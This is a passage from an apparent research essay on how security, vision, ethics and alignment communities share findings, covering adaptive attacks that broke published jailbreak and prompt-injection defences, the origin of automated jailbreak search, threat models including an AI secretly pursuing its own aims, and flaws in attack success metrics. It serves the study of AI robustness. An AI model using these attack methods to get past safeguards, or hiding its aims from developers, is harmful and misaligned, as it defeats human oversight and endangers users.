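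However, the brief has no figures for how often the clusters cite each other, and the way the clusters were built exaggerates their isolation. It also predates ChatGPT and the surge in jailbreak research that followed, so it mainly describes how separate the two lines of work were before language models brought them closer together.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, mapped words instead of citations. They searched two large publication databases for AI papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers found through the reference trails of 11 influential works, and read their way down from 2,783 candidates to 383. They then drew a map in which terms sit close together if they often occur in the same titles and abstracts. It has four clusters:

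- the motives for safety research, with terms about people, health and society
- safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing damage
- supervised learning, mostly about classifiers that cope with noisy data
- adversarial attacks and defences

Shared words are weak evidence of separate communities. Any paper on attacks will use words such as "adversarial" and "attack", so these terms would form a cluster even if every author also worked on alignment. The review also missed most of the research on jailbreaks, because its search closed on 1 November 2023, and much of what alignment researchers write, because it excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

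Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later checked whether safety and ethics papers discuss each other's ideas. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they expanded their earlier safety collection to 1,780 papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and compared it with 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences. They used a language model to score each paper, based on its full text where possible, from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field and from 1 to 4 on how far it combines ideas from both.

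Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Overall, 95.4% of papers scored low on both scales, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's outlook.

"Disengagement", which the paper defines as a deliberate refusal to engage, is a strong word for what the scores measure. A study of how to train a sturdier image classifier may have no reason to mention ethics. The label also covers many papers that do cite the other field, including about a third of all safety papers. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. When the two researchers rated 272 papers themselves, their agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and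 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings, so the higher figures aren't an independent check.

About 20% of the disengaged papers, or some 680, deal with robustness and resistance to attack. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 papers that connect the fields and 6 of the 32 hostile papers would do so too, but none do. Yet jailbreaking and data poisoning now come up at the ethics conferences too, so two communities can evidently take up the same kind of attack without anyone writing a paper that brings their concerns together.

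Attack methods may also have spread unevenly within alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study of ten papers. All four papers on red teaming, safety evaluation or robustness tested for the worst case by looking for the inputs most likely to cause failure. The other six, four on training models on human ratings of their answers and two on interpretability, did not. One person classified all ten papers, so this is little more than an anecdote, but a larger version of the study is planned.

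### How a field can be connected and clustered at once

The co-authorship network introduced in the previous section covers 200 safety papers and 1,815 authors at 363 institutions between 2015 and 2025. Over 95% of the authors are connected to one another through chains of co-authors, but academics and company researchers still form visibly distinct clusters.

Two groups of researchers can belong to the same component of a co-authorship network and still work almost entirely apart. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, and each person has written with ten others from their own group. That makes 250 links in each group. Five collaborations between the groups can join all 100 people into one component, but 99% of the links (500 out of 505) are still within a group. Being in the same component means only that some chain of co-authors connects any two people. The chain may be long, and any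 finding that passes along it from one group to the other may depend on those five pairs of people.

It also takes few links to put most researchers in one component. In a network with random links, an average of a little over three per person is enough to connect 95% of people. The comparison is rough, because co-authorship links come in bundles, and one paper by ten authors creates 45 of them. Still, a field would have to be very fragmented for most of its researchers not to be in one component.

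The social scientists who built the 200-paper network found that people with more than one affiliation link its parts. They ranked authors by betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but this group made up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile. Most had moved between universities, companies and non-profits mid-career.

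These percentages seem inconsistent, because a quarter of 1,815 authors is about 450 people, and 60% of that is 270, which is more than 10% of the whole network. Most authors probably score zero, which would explain the mismatch. Someone with a single paper can't be a shortcut between co-authors who are already linked to each other, so "above the 75th percentile" may describe a much smaller group than a quarter of the field. Part of the result also comes from how the score works, since an author usually needs at least two papers to score above zero, and more papers mean more chances to list a second employer. People who change jobs probably do carry ideas with them, but they may matter less than the network suggests.

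Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of the 200, but they are much less central than the leading universities. The team takes this as a sign that the companies' research is more inward-looking. One commenter suggested another reason, which is that fellows at non-profit programmes, whose mentors come from both companies and universities, may list the university where they are studying. That would make universities look more central than they are.

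The team also measured how strongly institutions prefer partners of their own type. The result was 0.087, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means they only work with their own type. A much larger study suggests that the sectors mix far less than that score implies.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) analysed AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and compared the share of papers with both academic and company authors to the share expected if authors teamed up at random. The observed share was typically 23% to 37% of the expected share, with no general rise.

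Both results can be true because a network of institutions contains only collaborations between institutions, so a paper written within one company has no effect on the 0.087. The preprint study counts such papers. Together, the figures suggest that companies are not very selective about the type of partner they work with, but often work with no outside partner. Co-authorship data will therefore miss much of what happens with vulnerability findings at developers.

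### Is insularity a problem?

Part of the alignment community has chosen to work outside academia, with its own funders, training programmes and websites. People disagree about whether this does harm, and *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article in Transformer, sets out both sides. Transformer discloses that it has a stake in the matter, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has also given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024.

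Some NLP researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, don't engage with academic venues and so "rediscover" existing methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn in their 2026 paper that the same thing can happen when two fields coexist without learning from each other. Neither source measures how often it happens.

The other main criticism is groupthink. Much research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, comes from a few overlapping groups of authors who already expected very powerful AI to arrive soon. A group of researchers quoted by Transformer compares this with the study of ape language about 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw. The comparison is a reason to have people with other expectations check the findings on scheming and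 help decide which attacks are serious, though it doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

Defenders reply that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says that even the fastest take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says it is much easier to work with people one already knows, because strangers have to be vetted first.

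These are good reasons to publish quickly and hire from a familiar circle, but much weaker reasons not to read other people's work, since security and vision researchers also post preprints that anyone can read immediately. The AI researcher David Krueger has listed three reasons that non-academic safety researchers give for staying away from machine-learning venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write papers for them, and they are too busy. Only the last is also a reason not to read, though it is a serious one when hundreds of papers on adversarial examples appear every month.

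Another defence of the separation is that some of it reflects real disagreement. Jha and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "alignment", including doing the task reliably, avoiding harm to society and preventing an AI takeover. These aims can conflict. For example, making a model less prone to invent facts reduces misinformation but also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about a takeover may not want without other safeguards. Jha and colleagues therefore recommend separate reviewers for different kinds of alignment research, and they think it is too early to unify safety and ethics as Roytburg and Miller propose.

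The case for separate reviewers seems weaker for attacks, because people with different aims can agree on whether a jailbreak works even if they may disagree about how much it matters. Roytburg and Miller use this agreement in one of their proposals, a shared benchmark on which a model must both resist jailbreaks and treat different groups of people fairly, so that neither field can improve its score by ignoring the other.

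An older argument, from around 2020, concerns how much the alignment community has to gain from outsiders. It came from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of AI safety. Academic AI research is so large, the argument went, that even a small relevant fraction could contribute as much to safety as everyone working on it deliberately. The proposed formula was:

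relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of that research that also helps with the safety of current systems. S is the share of AI research that works directly on the safety of current systems. SL is the fraction of current safety work that will still be useful for much more advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 4% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is 0.4% + 0.4% = 0.8%. Among 100,000 academics, roughly the top of the estimated range for that time, that is 800 people. The argument also assumed that work not aimed at advanced AI is 80% less useful, so the 800 count as 160. A review of the deliberate safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers.

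The inputs are guesses, and the argument's author warned against trusting the outputs. The most important objection was that alignment needs focused attention, so people working on something else will rarely solve its central problems. One critic guessed that the deliberate effort had produced about 70% of the value so far, despite its small size. Another commenter, who was helping hospitals test AI for radiology, disagreed, arguing that companies have to make their systems robust in order to sell them, so much robustness work will happen whatever the alignment community does.

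Since then, the number of outsiders has grown enormously, and most safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences now have no visible tie to the older safety organisations. The disagreement has therefore shifted from how many outsiders there are to whether their results apply to alignment research. Findings about attacks seem especially likely to apply, because a jailbreak that works on a commercial chatbot is evidence about the systems many alignment researchers study, whatever its discoverer was trying to achieve. Alignment researchers would probably lose more by missing these findings than by missing other outside work.

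### From these divides to vulnerability findings

Attack and alignment researchers could be more or less separate than safety and ethics researchers are. Security and vision researchers have their own conferences, so they have fewer chances to meet alignment researchers than ethics researchers do. But attack and alignment researchers use much the same tools, and they have no dispute comparable to the one over which harms deserve attention, which partly accounts for the split between safety and ethics.

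Co-authorship also tracks the spread of attacks less well than the spread of broader ideas. Two fields probably need to work together for some time to develop a common theory of harm, but a tester may need only the prompt or a piece of code to reuse a jailbreak. Attacks could therefore spread between fields that rarely write papers together, without the explanation of why they work.

Reanalyzing existing data could remove part of the uncertainty with fairly little work. Roytburg and Miller promised to release their code and filtered data once a venue accepted their paper, and one now has. Someone could divide their safety papers into those on attacks and robustness and those on alignment, then run the same tests on the links between the two groups. This would give the first direct estimate of that divide, at least for machine-learning and NLP conferences. Security and vision conferences would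 need a new search, because Roytburg and Miller took their keywords from surveys of safety and ethics, and a paper on fooling cameras may not contain any of them.

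## What has been lost when communities did not read each other?

Network statistics can show that two groups of researchers seldom work together, but not whether anyone is worse off for it. Histories of particular findings are better evidence of that. Only a few exist, and some come from people who felt that others had ignored their work, so they can't show how often findings get lost, but they can help explain why. Researchers may not have known of a finding, may have thought it irrelevant, or may have had little to gain from acting on it. Joint conferences and better search tools would help mainly when researchers didn't know of the finding.

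### Spam filters and the wrong start date

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on fooling machine-learning systems back to 2004, but many papers date it from 2013 or 2014, when researchers first reported adversarial examples for neural networks that recognise images. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past an email filter by changing a few words. These filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could disguise the words that most strongly suggested spam or add words typical of legitimate mail, and people could still read the message.

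Before 2010, researchers had proposed spreading a spam filter's weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words. Barreno and colleagues published a general classification of attacks on machine learning in 2006. NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, so neural-network researchers could hear about it without going to a security conference.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that made the subject famous, lists 13 references, none of them about spam, malware or earlier attacks on learning systems. Szegedy and colleagues weren't working on security. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to find out what networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, and were surprised that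 almost invisible alterations were enough.

Biggio's group published a similar method the same year, which it found by studying how to evade malware detectors. Goodfellow, who helped write the Szegedy paper and coined the term "adversarial examples" for it, calls the two discoveries concurrent in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). By his account, Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 and Szegedy's appeared on arXiv late that year, but an email from 2012 already mentions Szegedy's work. So neither group seems to have missed the other's paper, but Szegedy's team missed, or at least didn't cite, the previous nine years of work on spam and malware.

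Goodfellow also explains that few people in machine learning cared about such attacks before 2013 because models made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that mistakes caused on purpose weren't interesting. It was fairly reasonable to consider the attacks irrelevant. The image results were also new in an important way. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, point out that early classifications of attacks did not yet include the idea of a minimal change. They add that earlier researchers mostly studied security systems, such as spam filters, while later ones asked whether any use of machine learning was secure.

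The papers that followed are harder to excuse. Biggio and Roli cite 11 that implicitly accept the 2014 start date, and they class eight of these as computer security and three as computer vision. These are examples rather than a full count, but they suggest that security researchers who took up deep learning had lost track of the older work, as vision researchers had. Serban and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2020, writing that recent papers on deep networks "seem unaware of the earlier research". The two complaints aren't independent, since Serban and colleagues cite Biggio and Roli, who wrote some of the neglected papers themselves.

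Some effort was lost to duplication. Biggio's group showed in 2013 that an attacker without full knowledge of a model could train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead. Deep-learning researchers later developed the same idea independently and used it to defeat a defence called distillation. If the designers of distillation had known the earlier work, they could have tested their defence against this attack themselves.

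The more serious loss was the habit of writing down a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that a threat model usually covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and that without one nobody can properly test the claim that a defence works. The claim is trivially false if the attacker may do anything, including replacing the whole image, and impossible to refute if the defender may dismiss any successful attack as unfair.

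Szegedy's team had looked for the smallest change because they wanted to understand networks, but defence researchers turned this into a rule about how attackers behave. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, identified well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and couldn't find a convincing one. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture because viewers will put up with it, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

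Small changes are still a useful subject for basic research, as Goodfellow, who co-wrote that critique, argued the same summer. But the papers presented their defences as security improvements, and later tests showed that 18 defences were weaker than reported. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented some of these overestimates, especially in methods for detecting doctored images, whose designers often did not make clear whether the attacker could respond to the detector.

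Robustness is difficult to measure even with clear rules, so nobody can say how many of the 18 failures came from neglecting older security work. The delay is easier to estimate, because the security field's main objection had clearly reached the deep-learning researchers it was aimed at by July 2018, about four and a half years after the Szegedy paper. Gilmer and colleagues wrote their paper that month, and most of them worked at Google Brain, a centre of deep-learning research.

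### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Suppose a developer collects 100 known jailbreaks, builds a filter that blocks them all, and tests it on the same 100. The attack success rate will be 0%, but that is very little evidence of how the filter will perform against a new jailbreak written by someone who has studied it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Goodfellow explains that adaptive attacks matter because of who moves first. The defender will usually win if attackers have to commit first, because the defender can train on their attacks, but the problem is extremely difficult when the defender has to commit first, as anyone who releases a product does.

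By 2013, the malware researchers Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it. They credited the detector's complex, nonlinear design. Biggio and Roli suspected that the attack was better suited to linear detectors. Their group, with Šrndić and Laskov as co-authors, designed a successful attack on nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov then used it to show that detectors like their own were vulnerable. The error was soon corrected because the two groups worked together.

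Image researchers took longer to learn the same lesson. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and in 2018 they and Anish Athalye broke another group of defences. These make up most of the 18 failures that Gilmer and colleagues count. Carlini later took the lesson to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI and probably given in 2024. Carlini showed a defence, then recently published at IEEE S&P, whose accuracy under attack fell to about 5% after a one-character change to the test code. By then the field had produced over 9,000 papers and made little progress. Carlini told the audience, "Please learn from our mistakes", and predicted that work on language models would repeat them in a worse form because nobody knew how to test a language-model defence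 reliably.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) gave a similar warning in February, in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Evidence that it was justified came in October, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted several general search methods to each defence and held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but against adaptive attacks the rate was above 90% for most.

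| Kind of defence | Results of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95% (as low as 1% on a fixed test); RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tried; Meta SecAlign: 96% (2% on a fixed test) |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

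The rates aren't comparable across defences, because each defence had its own test and scoring method. Nasr and colleagues also allowed attackers a lot of computing power, so the results show that the defences can be beaten, but not how easily. They say filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Even so, a change from 2% to 96% is too large to attribute to details of the setup.

Nasr and colleagues also conclude that testing of language-model defences is "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. They say many researchers reuse fixed lists of prompts that worked on an older model, and those who search for new attacks usually use a standard method without adapting it to the defence. The 12 retests support this conclusion, but they are not a random sample, and nobody has counted how many papers used adaptive attacks in each period. The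 comparison is therefore the considered opinion of people who worked through both periods, including Carlini.

Ignorance of adaptive attacks can't be the whole explanation, because some of the people who built the defences evidently knew about them. Wagner co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers on broken image defences, and also co-wrote StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two of the 12 defences. Chawin Sitawarin helped create StruQ and was then one of the main contributors to the study that broke it.

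A better explanation is that the lesson is much harder to apply to text. For images, a standard algorithm that needs little compute finds weaknesses more reliably than any human can. For language models, the automated methods are slow, need a lot of compute and are less reliable than people. On a selection of cases, the best automated search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time, but few academic teams can recruit 500 attackers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini also co-authored, had made the general point some months earlier.

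Incentives probably matter as well. Researchers who work hard to break their own defence may be left with nothing to publish, while a fixed test takes little effort and tends to give an impressive number. The harm falls on whoever trusts that number. Model Armor, for example, is a commercial Google product, and the papers that Nasr and colleagues list as relying on fixed prompt sets include work by Meta's Llama team and xAI, which both develop major models.

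The result spread quickly. By January 2026, it had been cited in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors that read the internal activity of Google's models. Several of Nasr's co-authors were at Google DeepMind, which may explain the early citation. In May, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) called adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". Practice has probably changed less than opinion. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), published in April, most tests of defences still used fixed sets of attacks. In November, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reported that simply letting the attacker try again raised success by 8 to 40 percentage points across four defences and two models.

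Some defences do survive. The April study tested nine setups for keeping secrets from an attacker who learned from each failure. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check of the model's answers by ordinary program code held, letting nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check probably works best when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, but no developer can list every harmful answer.

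*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports a defence that held up, again one that works outside the model. Attack success fell from 4.2% to 2.6% when the attack became adaptive. This is strange, because an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of incomplete testing. Here it may just be noise, as the result is preliminary and has a sample size of three.

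### Worst-case testing within alignment research

Some alignment researchers may have adopted worst-case testing more than others. In the ten-paper pilot from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, all the papers on red teaming and robustness included such tests, but none of those on training from human feedback or interpretability did.

In the pilot, 40% of papers had worst-case results, but ten papers can establish little. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 69%, and it doesn't account for errors by the one person who classified the papers. The same method gives an upper limit of 39% for the six papers without such results, so worst-case testing could still be fairly common in those two areas. The split between areas is unlikely to be chance, since four positive results scattered at random among ten papers would land on the same four papers only once in 210 times.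 But the split is close to true by definition, because red teaming means looking for the worst case.

Another of the pilot's results doesn't have that problem. None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Alignment researchers seem willing to say they might be wrong, but there is no sign in these papers that anyone else had checked. The full study will cover at least 30 papers, and two people will classify each one.

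The pilot doesn't investigate why worst-case testing is missing. One possible reason appears in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, an essay by researchers who had trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman player of the board game Go. According to the essay, the safety community often assumed that systems would naturally become robust as they became more capable. People who assume this can read attack research and still expect the problem to go away. The Go result counts against this assumption, because the attacking program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo while using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo.

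The essay also helps show where the missing tests would matter most. In training from human feedback, people rate some of a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to score well with the second. If the second model wrongly gives high scores to certain bad answers, training pushes the first model towards those answers, much as an attacker would look for them. The second model's average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the process is safe. An interpretability tool used only to inspect a finished model is under much less of this pressure. The essay roughly rates the risk of exploitation as high for training from feedback and low to medium for inspection tools. Nobody has shown that skipping such tests caused actual harm, so any claim about what was lost in this case rests on argument.

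### How automated prompt search reached jailbreak research

Some findings do spread from one community to another. Between 2018 and 2020, NLP researchers developed ways to search automatically for words that change what a language model does. Some wanted to expose errors and others to get better answers. Few were thinking about chatbots that refuse requests, which hardly existed yet. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of 43 jailbreak methods by Zhou, Sun and Meng, places this kind of work, including the 2020 method AutoPrompt, at the start of the history of jailbreaks.

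In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported that existing NLP attacks were too weak to work reliably against models trained to behave well. It conjectured that improved attacks would succeed and urged researchers to look for them. Carlini, Nasr and several other attack specialists were among its authors. They told alignment researchers directly that if a misaligned model could threaten humanity, even one successful attack would be devastating.

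That same summer, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues published an improved version, an automated jailbreak method that built on AutoPrompt and cited it. The two papers came out so close together that the second was probably under way before the first appeared. Kolter (2023) presented the work that December in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk also published by FAR.AI, and joked about having thought it possible to leave adversarial attacks behind after years of research on them.

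The jailbreak paper came about three years after AutoPrompt, but little of that gap was delay, since researchers applied the older technique to aligned chatbots within about eight months of ChatGPT's launch. It helped that both fields worked with text, the older methods were public, and researchers with long experience of attacks on images knew what to look for. They also had a clear incentive, since a stronger attack makes a good paper. Testing one's own defence more strictly is much less rewarding, which may be why the attack spread so much faster than the lesson about adaptive testing.

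Nasr and colleagues describe how later defence researchers often ran the 2023 attack exactly as published and reported that their defences withstood it. Image researchers had learned years earlier to redesign an attack for each new defence, but these later researchers adopted the method without that habit.

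## Why is a result from one community hard to use in another?

A finding can reach researchers who then use it badly. For example, some knew about the 2023 jailbreak method but tested their defences against an unmodified copy of it. Someone using work from another community has to find it, understand what kind of attacker it assumes and work out what its scores mean. The work may also only show a weakness when they needed a fix.

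### Words with several meanings

The word "alignment" probably causes the most confusion. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings, which differ in their purpose and in what has to be aligned. If the purpose is to do tasks reliably, a system's measurable behaviour has to be aligned, so even making image captions more accurate counts as alignment. If it is to avoid harm to society, the system has to be aligned as people use it. If it is to prevent an AI takeover, the goals of a future, highly capable system have to be aligned. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in connection with takeovers, and other researchers then adopted it for their own purposes.

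Vision researchers use "alignment" in a fourth sense, for how closely an image model resembles biological vision. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) scored 118 models on 106 benchmarks, many of which compare a model with recordings from primate brains or with human behaviour, and attacked the models with a standard set of four methods. Average likeness to brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and average likeness to human behaviour explained about 7%. A few individual benchmarks, mostly about texture and shape, predicted robustness much better. These findings have little to do with whether a chatbot obeys its developer, but anyone who searches for "alignment" and "adversarial robustness" will find the paper because both terms are in its title.

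The terms "safety" and "security" cause similar trouble. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with two ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental damage. But an attacker who changes the message can also calculate a new checksum, so security requires a secret key.

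Many people don't follow this division. The *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers treat security as part of safety, while others do the reverse. Funding can depend on the choice of word. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while the US defence research agency DARPA had a separate programme for that work.

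Researchers also distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in different ways. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by the attacker's aim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as two steps of one attack, in which the injection delivers the instructions and the jailbreak gets the model past the rule that would have stopped it from following them. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker using "prompt injection" to get a model past its safety filters, which many others would call a jailbreak.

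Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) measured how far names for attacks diverge in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers, then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 attacks. A 2023 jailbreak method usually called GCG appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. Some of these names are probably trivial variants, such as the abbreviation and the full name, which a careful search would catch. Labels that are too broad are harder to allow for. One category, for altered images, contained 126 different attacks.

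*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on aligning AI with human values, gives a rough idea of how much a search can miss. The reviewers found 128 papers by searching and another 44 in those papers' reference lists, so the search missed about a quarter of the 172. The missed papers may have used other words, or the databases may not have held them. Adding search terms would find some of the papers that used other words, but it would also bring in more papers like the study of brain-like vision.

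### Different attackers

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a typical security threat model. The attacker wants harmful answers with as little effort as possible, and either sees only the model's replies or has full access to its inner workings. The attacker may revise a prompt after each refusal but can't retrain the model. Even security papers on the same subject can differ. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attacker may send only one prompt, so the benchmark doesn't cover jailbreaks that need a long conversation.

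Vision and alignment researchers often start from quite different assumptions:

| Field | Who attacks | What the attacker can do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A person with a stated goal | Anything within the stated limits | A breach of whatever needs protecting |
| Vision | A person with an image to alter | Change it very slightly, often with full knowledge of the model | A wrong label |
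| Alignment, on misuse | The user | Ask for dangerous help and try to get past refusals | Harm the developer wanted to prevent |
| Alignment, on misalignment | The AI system itself | Use its own access and abilities, perhaps while hiding its aims | Harm the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent |

In vision, the usual attack is a small mathematical problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

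Here x is the image, y is its correct label, δ is the change to the image, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change, no larger than ε, that makes the answer as wrong as possible. Hoak and colleagues set ε to at most 1/255, so the attacker could change each colour value in a pixel by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Attacks on language models, unlike those on vision models, have no simple limit on how much the input may change. An attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, and as Schwinn and colleagues explain, no simple measure of distance captures a change in meaning. Vision researchers can also check a test by letting the attack replace the whole picture. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with the test. This check doesn't work for language models because even unrestricted attacks often fail, so a failure could mean a strong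 defence or a weak test. Many papers also attack commercial models from outside. If the attack later stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has added a filter.

The two alignment rows in the table follow Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), whose paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from very advanced AI. On misuse, they think much as security researchers do, and they suggest giving testers full knowledge of the protections to make up for real attackers' greater effort. On misalignment, they borrow a different idea from security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. A jailbreak is directly relevant to misuse, but its relevance to misalignment is less clear, because it shows that trained refusals can fail on unusual inputs, not what the model would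 do when nobody is attacking it. Likewise, a filter that blocks users' jailbreaks would not stop a model from misbehaving on an ordinary request.

Security and safety researchers also think about probability differently. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to trigger a one-in-a-million fault every time. In a chatbot with ten million conversations a day, the same fault would occur by accident about ten times a day, which might be tolerable. It is also a mistake to dismiss a safety measure because attackers can beat it. Some image defences that failed against attackers still made models better at coping with ordinary noise.

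This difference helps explain a long-running argument about jailbreaks. Critics say that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb-making instructions are too naive to help anyone, so little harm results. Security researchers reply that the guardrail was supposed to hold and didn't. Both can be true of the same result. Qi and colleagues made a better point in 2024 for anyone deciding how urgently to act, which is that the harm from a broken guardrail grows with the model's abilities. Models have become far more capable since then.

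### Why success rates are not comparable

An attack success rate sounds like the share of attacks that work. In practice it is often the share of goals achieved, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain, and a paper may count a goal as achieved if any one of many tries works. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

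1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try of an attack has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% in 20 tries and 92% in 50. One paper could therefore report a 5% success rate and another 92% for the same attack, because the first measures success per try and the second measures whether any of 50 tries succeeds.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two jailbreak methods unequal numbers of tries. The new method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the new method could pick the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got a single answer. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

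The formula can't convert one paper's score into another's, because some requests are harder than others. An average of 5% might mean that every request works one time in 20, or that 5% of requests always work and the rest never do, in which case extra tries add nothing. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% across most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the settings made the answers more random, because more requests then had at least a small chance of working.

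They also tried asking one of the models the same harmful questions 50 times without a jailbreak, with the randomness of its answers set very high. This succeeded for 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

A judge is usually another AI model that decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The choice of judge can matter as much as the number of tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges to score 12 million answers from one small model, 30,000 for each of 400 requests. The success rate was 4.4% according to one judge and 0.3% according to the other, but even the stricter judge found at least one success for all but two of the requests. The same answers could therefore give a success rate of 0.3% or more than 99%, depending on the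 judge and on whether the rate is calculated per answer or per request.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't solve the problem either. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models on which half of attacks succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Suppose the judge's TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16% on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. The measured success rate would then be 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, although they are equally vulnerable.

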